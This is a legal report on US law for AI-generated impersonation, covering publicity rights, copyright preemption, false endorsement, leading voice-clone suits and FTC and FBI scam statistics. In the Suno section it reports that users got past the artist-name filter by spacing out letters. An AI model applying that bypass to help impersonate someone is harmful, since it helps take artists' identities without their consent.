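# Liability and Enforcement Gaps for AI-Generated Impersonation under United States Law

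## AI impersonation and the people it affects

AI impersonation is the use of generative AI to produce speech, images or video that pass for a real, identifiable person without that person's consent. The target may be a pop star, a company's finance chief or a private individual. United States law has no single claim that covers all of these cases. A victim has to rely on one of a growing number of recent statutes or on one of several older claims, most of which courts and legislatures created for other problems, such as advertisers using a celebrity's picture without paying.

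### Terms

A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated version of a real person's voice or appearance. Recent statutes and bills use the term, as does the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which applies it to recordings and images that "realistically but falsely depict an individual". The Office's definition is broader than AI impersonation because it includes replicas made with older digital tools and replicas that the person agreed to. For example, the singer Randy Travis, whose speech has been limited since a stroke, used generative AI to release his first new song in over a decade. The song contains a digital replica, but nobody impersonated Travis.

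Not every scam that uses a synthetic voice is AI impersonation. A scammer who claims to call from the tax office, using a synthetic voice that belongs to nobody, has committed fraud but has not imitated a real, identifiable person. Official statistics mostly do not separate such calls from scams that imitate real people.

A voice clone is a digital replica of a voice that can be made to say any text, and it now takes very little source material. McGlynn (2026) announced in August, in *Instant Voice Cloning is here!*, that customers of the voice-software company Voice-Swap need 10 to 20 seconds of clean speech. Speechify asks for 10 to 30 seconds, according to the product description in *zero-shot voice cloning*, and requires the customer to file a consent record with the speaker's full name and email address. A dishonest customer could presumably invent both. Consumer Reports found in *Do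 These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of the six companies failed to take basic steps against unauthorized cloning.

These figures come from sellers and apply to clean audio. *RVCBench*, a test of 18 open-source cloning models on 225 speakers, found that quality drops significantly under realistic conditions. It is unclear how much protection that gives, because a clone on a bad phone line only has to convince a frightened relative for a few minutes.

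### The person imitated and the person deceived

The cases the U.S. Copyright Office collected include advertisements in which an AI-generated Taylor Swift promoted a fake giveaway of Le Creuset cookware. Someone used Swift's identity to sell something without asking or paying her, and some fans may now think worse of her. The natural claims for the person imitated are the right of publicity, a state-law right to control commercial use of one's name, likeness or voice, and false endorsement, a federal claim that a use of someone's identity misleads buyers about sponsorship or approval.

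A fan who was deceived into paying for the cookware has lost money but has no legal interest in Swift's face, so the fan cannot use either of those claims. The fan instead has a claim for fraud or under a consumer-protection statute, which prohibits deceptive or unfair business practices. Swift must show that the advertisement used her identity, while the fan must generally show that the advertisement was misleading and caused the loss.

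Often either the person imitated or the person deceived has much to complain of, but not both. Sexually explicit replicas harm the person depicted even when every viewer knows they are fake. The Copyright Office cites a 2023 estimate by the firm Home Security Heroes that explicit material made up 98% of deepfake videos online, and that 99% of the people depicted in that material were women. In a different kind of case, scammers used replicas of a multinational company's staff on a video call to steal $25.6 million. The company bore the loss, while the employees whose faces appeared on the call had little to sue for.

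### The possible defendants

Suppose an employee of a marketing agency clones an actor's voice with a subscription tool, the agency's client puts the result in an advertisement, and a social network shows it to the public. This involves four parties besides the actor: the user who wrote the prompt, the developer of the tool, the business that used the output, and the platform that distributed it. The employee knows whose voice it is, but the client may know only what the agency told it. The developer has a sound file and a consent form, and the platform receives the advertisement as one of millions of uploads.

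Liability often depends on what a defendant did and knew, so a claim is harder to make the less the defendant had to do with the prompt. The U.S. Copyright Office has proposed a federal law under which a distributor would be directly liable only if it actually knew that the material was a replica of a particular person and that the person had not authorized it.

The people who make or spread a replica are often the hardest to find. The Office warns that those who spread replicas may be "anonymous or unreachable". Developers and platforms are easier to find and have money, but they also have better defenses, especially section 230, the 1996 federal law that shields online services from liability for content provided by someone else. Victims have sued them anyway. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors sued the company behind a voice generator. Others have sued over sexualized images from the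 chatbot Grok, where the developer and the platform belong to the same corporate group.

The law firm Wiley's *Is This Real?* (September 2026) warns companies both that their own synthetic marketing may infringe someone's rights and that outsiders may impersonate their executives and employees.

### State law, federal law and the course of a suit

Most of the law that protects a person's identity is state law, which varies by state. The U.S. Copyright Office found that some states recognize no right of publicity or privacy, that several require proof that the person's identity has commercial value, and that not all protect the voice. Federal law applies nationwide, but each statute covers a narrow subject. The Lanham Act, the trademark statute, prohibits false endorsement in commerce. The Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive business practices, but victims cannot sue under it. Copyright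 does not protect a voice or a face, because neither is a work of authorship.

Federal courts can decide state-law claims, for instance when the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake, or when the claim is brought with a related federal one. So a federal judge's ruling is often a ruling on New York or California law. Federal law can also displace state law altogether, which lawyers call preemption.

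A plaintiff starts a civil suit by filing a complaint that names a defendant, alleges facts and states the legal claims that follow from them. The plaintiff must then formally deliver the complaint to the defendant, which normally requires a name and an address. A defendant with lawyers will often respond with a motion to dismiss. In deciding that motion, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and considers only whether they would support a legal claim. If they would not, the case ends before anyone examines the evidence.

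If the claim survives, the parties move to discovery, where each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery is expensive, but in cases about AI tools it may be the plaintiff's only way to learn which recordings a developer used or which customer made a clone. Many cases settle before judgment. The others are decided at trial, or by the judge without a trial if the evidence leaves no facts in dispute.

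The 2025 ruling in *Lehrman v. Lovo* was on a motion to dismiss. A plaintiff who defeats such a motion has shown that the law recognizes the claim on the facts alleged, but has not yet proved those facts.

A winning plaintiff can ask for an injunction, a court order to stop the use or take the material down. It binds the defendant and those acting with the defendant, so it does little about strangers who have already copied the file. Damages compensate for proven loss, which private individuals struggle to show because an ordinary person's voice has no market price. Statutory damages avoid this problem by setting a sum the winner can recover without proving the amount of loss.

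Lawyers' fees are the other problem, because each side in the United States normally pays its own and a plaintiff can win and still lose money. Fee-shifting makes the loser pay the winner's fees, either only when the plaintiff wins or whichever side wins. Under the second kind, a losing plaintiff may owe the defendant's fees as well, which could deter the people the rule was meant to help. The Office recommended statutory damages, fees for the winning side, or both, so that people without money could use a new federal right.

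### What the official figures count

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, received more than a million reports of imposter scams in 2025. Reported losses were $3.5 billion, up nearly 20% in a year (FTC, 2026). Of these losses, the FTC's June release attributes nearly $1 billion to people posing as businesses and about $920 million to people posing as government (FTC, 2026). The FTC draws on Consumer Sentinel, a database that also takes in reports from law enforcement agencies, industry and non-profit organizations.

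None of these FTC totals counts AI cases separately, and many of the reports don't involve imitating a particular person. Reports of government imposters rose 40%, partly because of fake text messages about unpaid road tolls, which scammers can send without cloning anyone or copying a real official.

The second source is the Internet Crime Complaint Center, where the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) collects complaints from the public. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) records 32,424 complaints of government impersonation and $797.9 million in losses. Government Executive (2026) gives the previous year's figures as some 17,300 complaints and about $405 million, so both roughly doubled. The FBI also marks complaints that mention AI, which makes a comparison possible:

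| Type of complaint, 2025 | All complaints | All losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 4,356 | $632.0 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929.3 million | 626 | $19.0 million |
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $797.9 million | 260 | $7.1 million |
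| Identity theft | 31,675 | $185.8 million | 460 | $1.6 million |
| Harassment and stalking | 21,557 | $27.7 million | 763 | $1.4 million |
| Total, including other types | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

Fewer than 1% of the government-impersonation complaints mention AI. Scammers probably used it in more of them, since a victim who never suspected a clone will not report one, and the FBI says that many victims of investment scams do not realize how far AI may be involved. The breakdown by crime type is also incomplete, with about 13,500 AI complaints listed under particular types and nearly 9,000 with no type shown.

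The AI label also leads to overcounting, because it applies to any complaint that mentions AI, including those about scammers who used a chatbot to write their messages but imitated nobody. The $893 million could therefore be well above or below the true total for AI impersonation. The FBI's closest figure for cloned voices of relatives covers "distress" scams, in which a caller mimics a family member in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these scams in 2025.

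Reporting is generally incomplete. Greisman, an FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, called reported losses a fraction of actual losses. The FBI's figures also cannot be added to the FTC's, because the same incident may appear in both.

The bigger omission for this report is the people who are imitated, because both agencies measure money lost to fraud. An actor whose cloned voice is used to sell insurance may never file a complaint, and a teenager whose classmates share a fake nude of them has no financial loss to report. Some of these cases are probably recorded as harassment or identity theft, where the dollar amounts are small and are a poor measure of the harm.

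### Gaps in the law and gaps in enforcement

A person with no public profile may have no legal claim if a neighbor clones their voice for a cruel recording and posts it online for free. State publicity rights typically apply only to commercial uses, and the neighbor is not selling anything. Unless the facts fit another claim, such as defamation, the person may have no case even if the neighbor confesses. In that case, the gap is in the law itself, which provides no claim for the harm.

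The U.S. Copyright Office also mentions an attorney who heard a son's cloned voice ask for $9,000 by wire to post a bond. A parent who pays in such a case has a fraud claim, which every state recognizes. But the caller's number is disconnected, the caller is quite possibly abroad, and a lawyer could easily cost more than $9,000. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that about four in five people who complained to the FTC of imposter scams had lost nothing, and that the median loss among the rest was $700. This is an enforcement gap because victims have a claim but either have no way to pursue it or would find it not worth pursuing.

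One way to tell a gap in the law from a gap in enforcement is to ask whether the victim would still lose if the defendant were known, solvent and within reach of an American court, and the lawyer worked for free. If so, the gap is in the law. The two gaps need different remedies. A new right would help the neighbor's victim but not the parent, who already has one. Statutory damages and fee-shifting can make a $700 claim worth bringing, but only if the victim can find the defendant.

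Whether the gap is in the law or in its enforcement can depend on the defendant, even within a single case. A fan who paid for the fake cookware has a good fraud claim against the advertiser, but the advertiser has vanished, so the gap is in enforcement. Section 230 may leave the fan with no claim at all against the platform that showed the advertisement, and Congress created that gap in the law on purpose.

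## Right of publicity: what the imitated person must prove

When someone clones a person's voice or face for profit, that person will usually look first to the right of publicity. The right varies by state, and small differences in wording can decide a case. New York and California matter most because much of the entertainment industry works there and the leading AI suits rest on their law.

### New York

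New York's legislature created the state's right of publicity in 1903, a year after the state's highest court ruled against a young woman named Abigail Roberson. A flour company had printed some 25,000 posters with her portrait without asking her, and the court held that the common law, meaning law made by judges rather than legislatures, gave her no claim. The statute, now sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law, makes using a person's portrait this way a misdemeanor and lets the person sue.

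The plaintiff must prove that the defendant used their name, portrait, picture or voice in New York, for advertising or trade, and without their written consent. The plaintiff does not have to be famous (Roberson was not) or prove that the defendant knew whose face or voice it was, although punitive damages are available if the defendant did know. Courts treat a use as advertising if it is part of a solicitation for a particular product or service, and as trade if it would draw customers to the business.

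In New York, a plaintiff has only one year to sue, starting when the defendant first publishes the material, even if the plaintiff learns of it later. New York courts recognize no common-law right of publicity, and they generally dismiss claims such as unjust enrichment that rest on the same unauthorized use.

### California and the other states

A California plaintiff has two claims and normally brings both. Section 3344 of the Civil Code applies to anyone who knowingly uses another person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness in products, advertising or sales without prior consent. The common-law claim covers any use of a person's identity without consent that gives the defendant an advantage and causes some injury. Under the common-law claim, the advantage need not be commercial, and an honest mistake is no defense.

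| | New York, sections 50 and 51 | California, section 3344 | California, common law |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claim protects | Name, portrait, picture, voice | Name, voice, signature, photograph, likeness | Identity, however the defendant evokes it |
| Kind of use | Advertising or trade, in New York | In products, or in advertising or selling | Any use to the defendant's advantage |
| Defendant's knowledge | Not needed for liability | Needed | Not needed |
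| Consent that defeats the claim | Written | Prior | Any |
| Time to sue | One year | Two years | Two years |

In Indiana, Ohio and Pennsylvania, the plaintiff must also prove that their identity has commercial value. A singer can do this easily, but a schoolteacher who has never earned money from their voice may not be able to. Some courts soften such requirements by reasoning that the defendant's use of an identity shows that it had value. In states where neither the legislature nor the higher courts have settled whether the right of publicity exists, the plaintiff must first persuade a judge to recognize it.

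Differences among state publicity laws also complicate suits on behalf of people across the country. In August 2026 the musicians Jason Isbell and David Lowery brought a class action against Suno, whose software generates songs from written prompts. Suno objected that the four original plaintiffs could not sue under the laws of states where they did not live. *16 Artists Join Suno Class Action As Judge Denies Dismissal* (Houghton, 2026) reports that 16 more artists joined in November, including living plaintiffs from ten more states and the heirs of two dead musicians. The suit now relies on the publicity laws of 14 states and Puerto Rico. An individual victim cannot add other states' laws in this way, and someone who lives in a state with a weak right generally cannot sue under California's.

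### Imitation before AI

The AI plaintiffs rely heavily on three older cases about imitation, two from California and one from New York.

In *Midler v. Ford Motor Co.* (1988), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose area includes California, held that a company commits a wrong when it deliberately imitates a professional singer's distinctive and widely known voice to sell a product. In the mid-1980s, Ford's advertising agency wanted the original singers of 1970s hits for a series of television commercials. Bette Midler's agent refused, but the agency had a license for the song, so it hired one of Midler's former backup singers and told her to sound as much like Midler's record as she could.

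The ruling for Midler rested on her common-law claim. She lost under section 3344 because the court read "voice" in that statute to mean the plaintiff's own voice, and Ford had used someone else's.

*White v. Samsung* (1992) went further. Samsung's advertisement showed a robot in a blond wig, gown and jewelry, standing next to a letter board like the one on the game show *Wheel of Fortune*. Vanna White, who turned the letters on the show, sued. The same court found the robot too crude to be her "likeness" under the statute but let her common-law claim proceed, because viewers would have little doubt that the advertisement referred to her. A defendant can therefore be liable under California law without using the plaintiff's name, face or voice.

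It is unclear whether a voice clone counts as the plaintiff's own voice, which section 3344 covers, or as an imitation, which would leave only the common-law claim. Nobody's vocal cords produced the sound, but software may have derived it from hours of the plaintiff's speech. The answer affects the remedies and what the plaintiff must prove, and no California appellate court seems to have settled it.

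In the New York case *Lohan v. Take-Two Interactive* (2018), the actress Lindsay Lohan claimed that the makers of the video game *Grand Theft Auto V* had based a character and some promotional art on her. The state's highest court held that a computer-generated figure can be a "portrait" under the Civil Rights Law. It dismissed her suit because it found that the art showed a generic young woman at the beach, and nobody could reasonably recognize Lohan in it. Later plaintiffs cite the case for its holding on computer-generated figures.

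### *Lehrman v. Lovo*

The fullest ruling on AI voice clones so far is *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc.* (Oetken, 2025), issued by a federal judge in Manhattan. It decided a motion to dismiss, so the facts below are the complaint's allegations.

Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage are voice-over actors in New York. In May 2020 an anonymous user of the freelance marketplace Fiverr hired Lehrman to record scripts for "research purposes only". Lehrman asked for and received a guarantee that nobody would use the recordings for anything else, and the user paid him $1,200. Sage had made a similar deal for $400 in October 2019 with a user called "tomlsg", who described the material as test scripts for radio advertisements, for internal use only. Lehrman's buyer was an employee of Lovo, which sells AI-generated voice-overs by subscription. The complaint identifies Sage's buyer as a Lovo co-founder.

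In July 2023 the two actors listened to a podcast about the Hollywood strikes and heard an artificial narrator who sounded identical to Lehrman. They traced the voice to Lovo, which was selling it as "Kyle Snow" and a clone of Sage's voice as "Sally Coleman". According to the complaint, Kyle Snow was the default voice of Lovo's software, which may have put it into thousands of customers' projects. Lovo had also played part of Sage's real recording next to the clone in pitches to investors. After the actors' lawyers complained, Lovo replied that it had permission, that the two voices were not popular, and that it had taken them down. The actors dispute all three claims. They sued in May 2024 on behalf of themselves and other voice actors whose voices Lovo had used.

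Lovo mainly argued that New York law does not cover voice clones of living people. In 2021 the legislature had added a provision on digital replicas of dead people, and Lovo said that by mentioning only the dead, it had excluded the living. Oetken disagreed because *Lohan* had established three years earlier that the statute covered computer-generated images of living people, so the legislature had no reason to say so again. He saw no reason to read "voice" more narrowly than "picture", and thought "voice" was, if anything, the broader word because it is not tied to any medium.

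The judge also relied on the purpose of the statute, which New York's courts have long described as protecting identity. In a 1984 case, a mother and daughter could sue over an advertisement that showed them from behind if people who knew them could recognize them in the picture. The judge reasoned that if the statute did not cover voice clones, businesses could freely take anyone's identity. He thought AI might make this problem worse than before, because a short sample is allegedly enough to create a voice that can say anything, indefinitely.

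Lovo then pointed out that it had never used the actors' names. New York courts have often dismissed claims over fictional characters with invented names, including a former brokerage executive's claim that a character in *The Wolf of Wall Street* was modeled on him. But in those cases the character shared a few traits with the plaintiff, and the defendant had not taken the plaintiff's picture or voice. Lehrman and Sage alleged that Lovo had copied their voices whole. If a made-up name were a defense to such copying, anyone selling a clone could avoid the statute by relabeling it, which Oetken called a "massive, judicially created loophole".

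Lovo's best argument was the one-year limit. It had published clones of both voices well before May 2023, a year before the suit. New York does not delay the deadline for plaintiffs who could not have known, so it was not enough that the actors sued within a year of hearing the podcast. The claim survived for now under a rule that a new publication starts a new one-year period. In older cases the defendant had kept circulating a single photograph or commercial, but Lovo's software kept producing new recordings in the actors' voices and, according to the complaint, was still doing so in September 2023. The judge thought that if the republication rule applied anywhere, it applied here, but he left the final answer to the evidence.

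That reasoning helps people whose clones are still on sale in a voice library. It does much less for someone who discovers a single fake advertisement 18 months after it first ran, because the ordinary rule covers fixed items of that kind. In New York, this person probably lost the claim before discovering the advertisement.

The actors had little trouble with the remaining elements. Lovo sold subscriptions to New Yorkers and did not exclude the state from its online marketing, which was enough to establish use in New York. Tutorials and promotional articles in the cloned voices counted as use for advertising or trade. Oetken added that Lovo's subscribers could be liable under the same sections if they used the clones commercially. The contract claims also survived, but they are unavailable to a victim who never had a contract with the cloner. Most of the federal trademark and copyright claims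 failed, while a claim under New York's consumer-protection law went forward.

The opinion is careful, and most of its logic would also apply to faces. But a federal trial judge's reading of New York law does not bind the state's courts, and New York's highest court has not ruled on voice clones. As of December 2026, the July 2025 opinion is the latest known ruling in the case, and there is no public sign of a trial, settlement or appeal.

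### Why copyright does not protect a voice

Lehrman and Sage held registered copyrights in their recordings, but copyright did little for them. Copyright protects original works of authorship that someone has fixed in a lasting form, such as a recording. A recorded reading of a script qualifies, but the voice itself does not, because nobody authored it and no recording contains the whole of it. The owner of a sound recording can stop others from duplicating the actual sounds, but the Copyright Act expressly allows new recordings that imitate them, however closely.

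Oetken therefore allowed Sage's copyright claim over the investor presentation, where Lovo had played her real recording. He rejected both actors' claims over the clones' output because the clones spoke new words and so reproduced no recording. He also rejected the claim that Lovo infringed by training its software on the recordings, because the complaint never explained what training involves, but he allowed the actors to try again. Even if a training claim succeeds, it belongs to the recording's owner, which for a singer is often the record label.

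Copyright can also hurt the person imitated, because federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. It can do so even where it does not protect the material at issue. If a court decided that cloning a voice was really a matter of copying recordings, the plaintiff could lose the state claim and have no copyright claim to replace it. Google made this argument against the radio host David Greene.

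Greene hosted NPR's *Morning Edition*. In the fall of 2024, a former colleague who had heard Google's NotebookLM emailed to ask whether he had licensed his voice to the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). NotebookLM turns a user's documents into a podcast with two artificial hosts. In *Greene v. Google* (2026), filed in a California state court in January 2026, Greene accuses Google of deliberate theft. He alleges that the default male host has his sound, tone, cadence and mannerisms. He brings both of California's publicity claims, as well as claims for unfair competition and unjust enrichment.

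Google moved the case to federal court, arguing that Greene was really complaining about copied broadcasts. In July 2026 Judge Charles Breyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of California sent it back to state court. His order, *Greene v. Google LLC* (2026), relies on the difference between what goes into an AI system and what comes out. Greene mentions copying only to explain how Google got the voice. The injury in each of his four claims is that the product sounds like him, and a voice is not within the subject matter of copyright. Google also argued that *Midler* concerned a human mimic, but Breyer answered that it was about imitating voices in general.

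Breyer contrasted Greene's case with two in which copyright did displace the state claim. In one, a singer objected to another record's use of a sample from her song, and in the other, actors objected to the distribution of a film containing their performances. Both complaints were about a particular recorded performance. A plaintiff therefore has a good chance of avoiding the copyright defense by alleging that the product speaks in her voice, but invites it by alleging that the defendant copied her recordings. Breyer noted that copyright would displace Greene's own unfair-competition claim to the extent that it attacked the copying itself. This reasoning could weaken the claims of the book narrators and others who are suing Google and Meta over the use of their voices to develop AI systems. MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026) reported in August that both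 companies had asked federal judges to dismiss those suits.

Breyer's order decided only which court should hear the case. Federal judges must resolve doubts in favor of sending a case back to state court, so the order is weaker support on copyright than it first appears, and Google can raise its copyright defense again in some form. A California judge has since overruled Google's demurrer, the state's equivalent of a motion to dismiss, according to *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court* (Coats, 2026). No court has yet decided whether the voice is Greene's.

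### Proving whose voice it is

Mediaite's *NPR Host Sues Google Claiming AI Podcast Tool Stole His Voice* quotes a Google spokesperson who called the allegations baseless and said the male voice came from a professional actor whom Google had hired and paid. If that is true, and nobody told the actor to sound like Greene, the resemblance is a coincidence and Greene should lose. A working actor has as much right to sell a voice as a famous person does. *Midler* requires deliberate imitation, and section 3344 requires knowing use and, on the Ninth Circuit's reading, use of the plaintiff's own voice.

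Greene has tried to avoid this problem by alleging in his complaint that Google made the host sound like him "regardless of the precise technical means used", which covers both cloning and a coached actor. If Google trained the voice on his broadcasts, he has an argument under section 3344. If it coached an actor, his case resembles Midler's, and he probably needs the common-law claim.

*AI Voice Misappropriation Lawsuit Against Google Returns to California State Court* (Vondran, 2026), a lawyer's commentary on the case, lists evidence that could show listeners identify the voice with Greene: messages from people who independently made the connection, surveys, and expert comparison of pitch, phrasing and pauses. A general resemblance to a public-radio host may not be enough, since such hosts tend to sound alike. Proof of Google's knowledge has to come mostly from its own files, such as the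 instructions to the actor, the training data, and any internal message that mentions Greene. Greene can get those files only through discovery, which makes the early rulings more important to his case than they may seem.

The imitated person's case is much easier to prove if the defendant first asked for permission and was refused. Ford's agency had asked Midler first, and she had refused. In 2024 the actress Scarlett Johansson objected to "Sky", a voice in OpenAI's ChatGPT, and disclosed that she had declined the company's request to license her voice. OpenAI said that it had cast another actress before approaching Johansson and that the voice was not an imitation, but it withdrew Sky and the dispute never reached a court.

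Lehrman and Sage had better evidence than most victims can expect. Lovo's lawyers confirmed in writing that the two clones came from the actors' recordings, and Lovo had boasted that its clones were practically indistinguishable from the originals and published a side-by-side comparison of Sage and her clone. A private person whose voice turns up in an anonymous advertisement has no such evidence. Strangers will not recognize the voice, so the proof may rest on the testimony of relatives and coworkers. Their testimony can satisfy New York's test in principle, but it is weak evidence for a lawsuit.

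Some developers may avoid publicity claims by blending many voices so that no single speaker is identifiable. In their complaint against Lovo, the plaintiffs stressed that the two voices were direct copies and not blends of many speakers, and Oetken distinguished taking a whole voice from taking attributes such as tone or pitch. On that reasoning, if a company blended 50 actors into one narrator not recognizable as any of them, none of the 50 would have a publicity claim, although together they might lose as much work as Lehrman did.

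### Style and identity

The suit against Suno concerns the same line, but Suno's users can ask for a particular artist by name. The company says they do not get that artist. According to Klein (2026), in *Suno Asks Judge to Dismiss Isbell Likeness Suit, Citing First Amendment*, Suno's software translates a name into descriptive tags, so that "Duran Duran" becomes "New wave, Synth-pop, Pop rock". Its lawyers compare a prompt to a producer asking the band for "more of a Jason Isbell vibe", and argue that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects this use of names. They also argue that Congress chose not to give anyone ownership of a musical style, and that state publicity claims would create "a shadow state law IP regime" alongside copyright.

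The musicians respond that the filter does not catch every name. Users have bypassed it by typing a name with spaces between the letters, as in "t a y l o r s w i f t". According to Houghton, the amended complaint alleges that the version Suno released in September 2026 still accepts some names as prompts. A request for the late salsa bandleader "Willie Colón" allegedly produced trombone salsa with his name in the lyrics. Suno says that it trained this version only on licensed music. The plaintiffs reply that a record label has the right to license its recordings but not the artist's identity, which seems correct unless the artist's contract gave the label that right too.

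Both sides have a fair point, depending on the output. Isbell has no good claim against a folk-rock song that merely resembles his work, because it takes only a style. A song in a voice that listeners take for his is much closer to *Midler*. The judge has not yet ruled on this question. She denied Suno's motion on November 25 only because the new complaint had replaced the one the motion attacked. Law360's *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement* describes separate suits in California in which the owners of Elvis Presley's and Eminem's music rights accuse Suno of taking the artists' voice, image and likeness.

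### Where the right stops

A plaintiff who proves identity must also show that the law covers the defendant's use of it. A neighbor who posts a cruel recording for free and schoolmates who share a fake nude normally fall outside both New York's statute and section 3344. California's common-law claim might reach some of them, since it also covers noncommercial advantages, but the plaintiff would still have to identify the advantage.

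If a scammer clones a son's voice and calls the father to ask for bail money, the son has no obvious claim under either statute. The scammer is after money, but the call does not promote a product or draw customers to a business. The son might have a claim under California's common law, because the scammer used his identity and gained by it, but that claim would be worth little because the father bore the loss.

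In almost every state, the right of publicity does not cover news. Section 3344 exempts news, public affairs and sports broadcasts, and also political campaigns, so a candidate whose opponent clones their voice for a campaign video cannot sue under it. New York's courts reached a similar result by reading "trade" to exclude matters of public interest, and they apply this exception broadly. In 2000 the state's highest court rejected a claim by a 14-year-old model whose photographs a teen magazine had printed next to a letter from a girl who described having sex with three boys while drunk. Readers could easily have taken the model for the letter writer, but the court rejected the claim because the subject was of public interest, the pictures had a real connection to it, and the article was not an advertisement in disguise.

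The newsworthiness exception does not cover a substantially fictional account just because its subject is real. Courts still cite a 1960s New York case for this rule, in which the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn won against the publisher of a biography full of invented scenes and dialogue. A fabricated interview with a real person, published to attract paying readers, looks a lot like Spahn's biography. This argument may be the best route for victims of fake news clips, though the clip must still be used for purposes of trade.

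When a creative work uses a person's likeness, California courts ask whether the work is transformative. In *Comedy III Productions v. Gary Saderup* (2001), an artist had sold T-shirts with his charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The state's supreme court asked whether the celebrities' likeness was raw material for something new or "the very sum and substance of the work". The artist lost because his drawing, though skillful, simply depicted the Stooges. Two years later the same court protected a comic book that had turned the musicians Johnny and Edgar Winter into half-worm villains.

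Courts have applied this test to digital people in video-game cases. The band No Doubt had licensed its members' images for the game *Band Hero*, but users could unlock the avatars and have them perform other artists' songs, including a Rolling Stones song that Gwen Stefani's avatar sang in a man's voice. In 2011 a California appeals court held that these uses were not transformative, because the avatars were exact copies doing what the band was famous for. In 2013 two federal appeals courts ruled for college football players whose likenesses Electronic Arts had used in its games, down to height, weight and jersey number. Users' ability to alter the avatars did not change the result in either case.

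An AI developer who sells faithful clones would struggle under this test because fidelity is the selling point and the customer's ability to make the clone say new things resembles the *Band Hero* feature that failed it. A user who clones a politician's voice for an absurd musical has a much stronger argument. New York has not adopted the test, but it protects many of the same works by not treating fiction and satire as trade. A lower New York court had dismissed Lohan's suit on that ground before the state's highest court found that she was not recognizable.

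A parody defense also usually succeeds, unless the parody advertises something else. In 1996 a federal appeals court protected trading cards that mocked baseball players' salaries and egos, although the text of Oklahoma's publicity statute prohibited them. Samsung had earlier raised parody as a defense against Vanna White, but the court in that case rejected it because Samsung's joke served mainly to sell video recorders.

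### Free speech

Each of these exceptions leaves some imitated person without a claim, but many defenders of free speech would say that several of them make the right tolerable. Without limits, politicians could use the right of publicity to stop satirists from depicting them, and celebrities could use it against biographers. Judge Alex Kozinski made a similar point when the Ninth Circuit declined to rehear *White*. He thought the decision had given celebrities control over anything that reminds the public of them, and that culture depends on borrowing from what came before.

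The argument is strong for news, parody and transformative works, and fairly strong for the commercial-use requirement, which keeps ordinary talk about people out of court. It is weaker for realistic clones than for the speech Kozinski had in mind. Unlike a cartoon of a senator, a flawless recording of something the senator never said may give the listener no sign that it is a comment. The Supreme Court also held in *Zacchini v. Scripps-Howard* (1977) that the First Amendment did not protect a television station that had broadcast a human cannonball's entire act on a news program, because doing so threatened the performer's living. Voice actors can make a similar argument about clones that replace them.

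Several other limits have little to do with protecting speech, including New York's one-year deadline, which can run out before the victim hears of the clone, and Ohio's requirement that an identity have commercial value. The two statutes also do not cover the scammer's phone call, because their drafters were thinking of advertisements. Free speech does not protect that call, and a legislature could close the gap without restricting satire or news.

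## False endorsement under the Lanham Act

An imitated person whom publicity law does not protect may still have a federal claim for false endorsement, also called false association, under section 43(a)(1)(A) of the Lanham Act. The claim is available in every state, including those that recognize no right of publicity. The Act sets no deadline for suing, so judges decide whether a plaintiff waited too long using the closest state limit as a guide. That limit is six years in New York and four in California. A New Yorker who has missed the one-year deadline for a publicity claim could therefore still bring a false endorsement claim. Unlike a publicity claim, it requires her to prove that consumers were likely to think she had approved of the product.

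### What the plaintiff must prove

The provision applies to anyone who uses in commerce, in connection with goods or services, a "name, symbol, or device" that is likely to confuse people about whether someone else sponsors or approves of those goods or services.

The plaintiff needs a mark, or something courts will treat as one. A mark is a sign buyers use to recognize where goods come from, such as the brand name on a bottle. It doesn't have to be registered, but it must be distinctive, either by its nature or because buyers have learned to connect it with a single source ("secondary meaning").

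The defendant must also have used the mark in commerce and in connection with goods or services. A neighbor who posts a cruel recording but sells nothing is therefore safe from this claim, as he is from most publicity statutes.

Finally, the use must be likely to confuse consumers. Federal courts in New York weigh eight factors, including the strength of the plaintiff's mark and its similarity to the defendant's. When the mark is a person's identity, its strength depends largely on whether consumers recognize the person. The plaintiff does not have to show that the defendant meant to mislead, that the likeness was exact, or that the confusion affected anyone's decision to buy. In *the continuing merger of TM and the right of publicity*, Harvard law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) objects to a California ruling that required only misuse of a mark and likely confusion, without proof that the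 confusion mattered or did harm.

### How a person came to count as a mark

Trademark law mostly concerns brands, and courts extended it to people through cases about celebrities. In *Allen v. National Video* (1985), a chain of video rental stores advertised with a lookalike of Woody Allen. Allen won under the Lanham Act because customers were likely to think he had endorsed the chain, and the judge avoided deciding whether a lookalike's photograph counted as Allen's own portrait under New York's publicity statute. In *White v. Samsung*, the case about the robot in the blond wig, the Ninth Circuit also revived Vanna White's Lanham Act claim and held that the "mark" in a celebrity endorsement case is the celebrity's persona.

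In *Facenda v. N.F.L. Films* (2008), a federal appeals court in Philadelphia read "name, symbol, or device" to include a person's voice. John Facenda had narrated football films for many years, and after his death N.F.L. Films used altered recordings of his voice in a television program about the making of a football video game. The court sent the question of confusion to trial.

Less famous plaintiffs have done worse. In *Electra v. 59 Murray Enterprises* (2021) and *Souza v. Exotic Island Enterprises* (2023), professional models sued strip clubs for using their photographs in promotions. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, accepted that people can bring such endorsement claims but ruled against the models because they had not shown that confusion was likely. Someone who does not recognize a model will probably see the picture as decoration rather than a personal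 recommendation.

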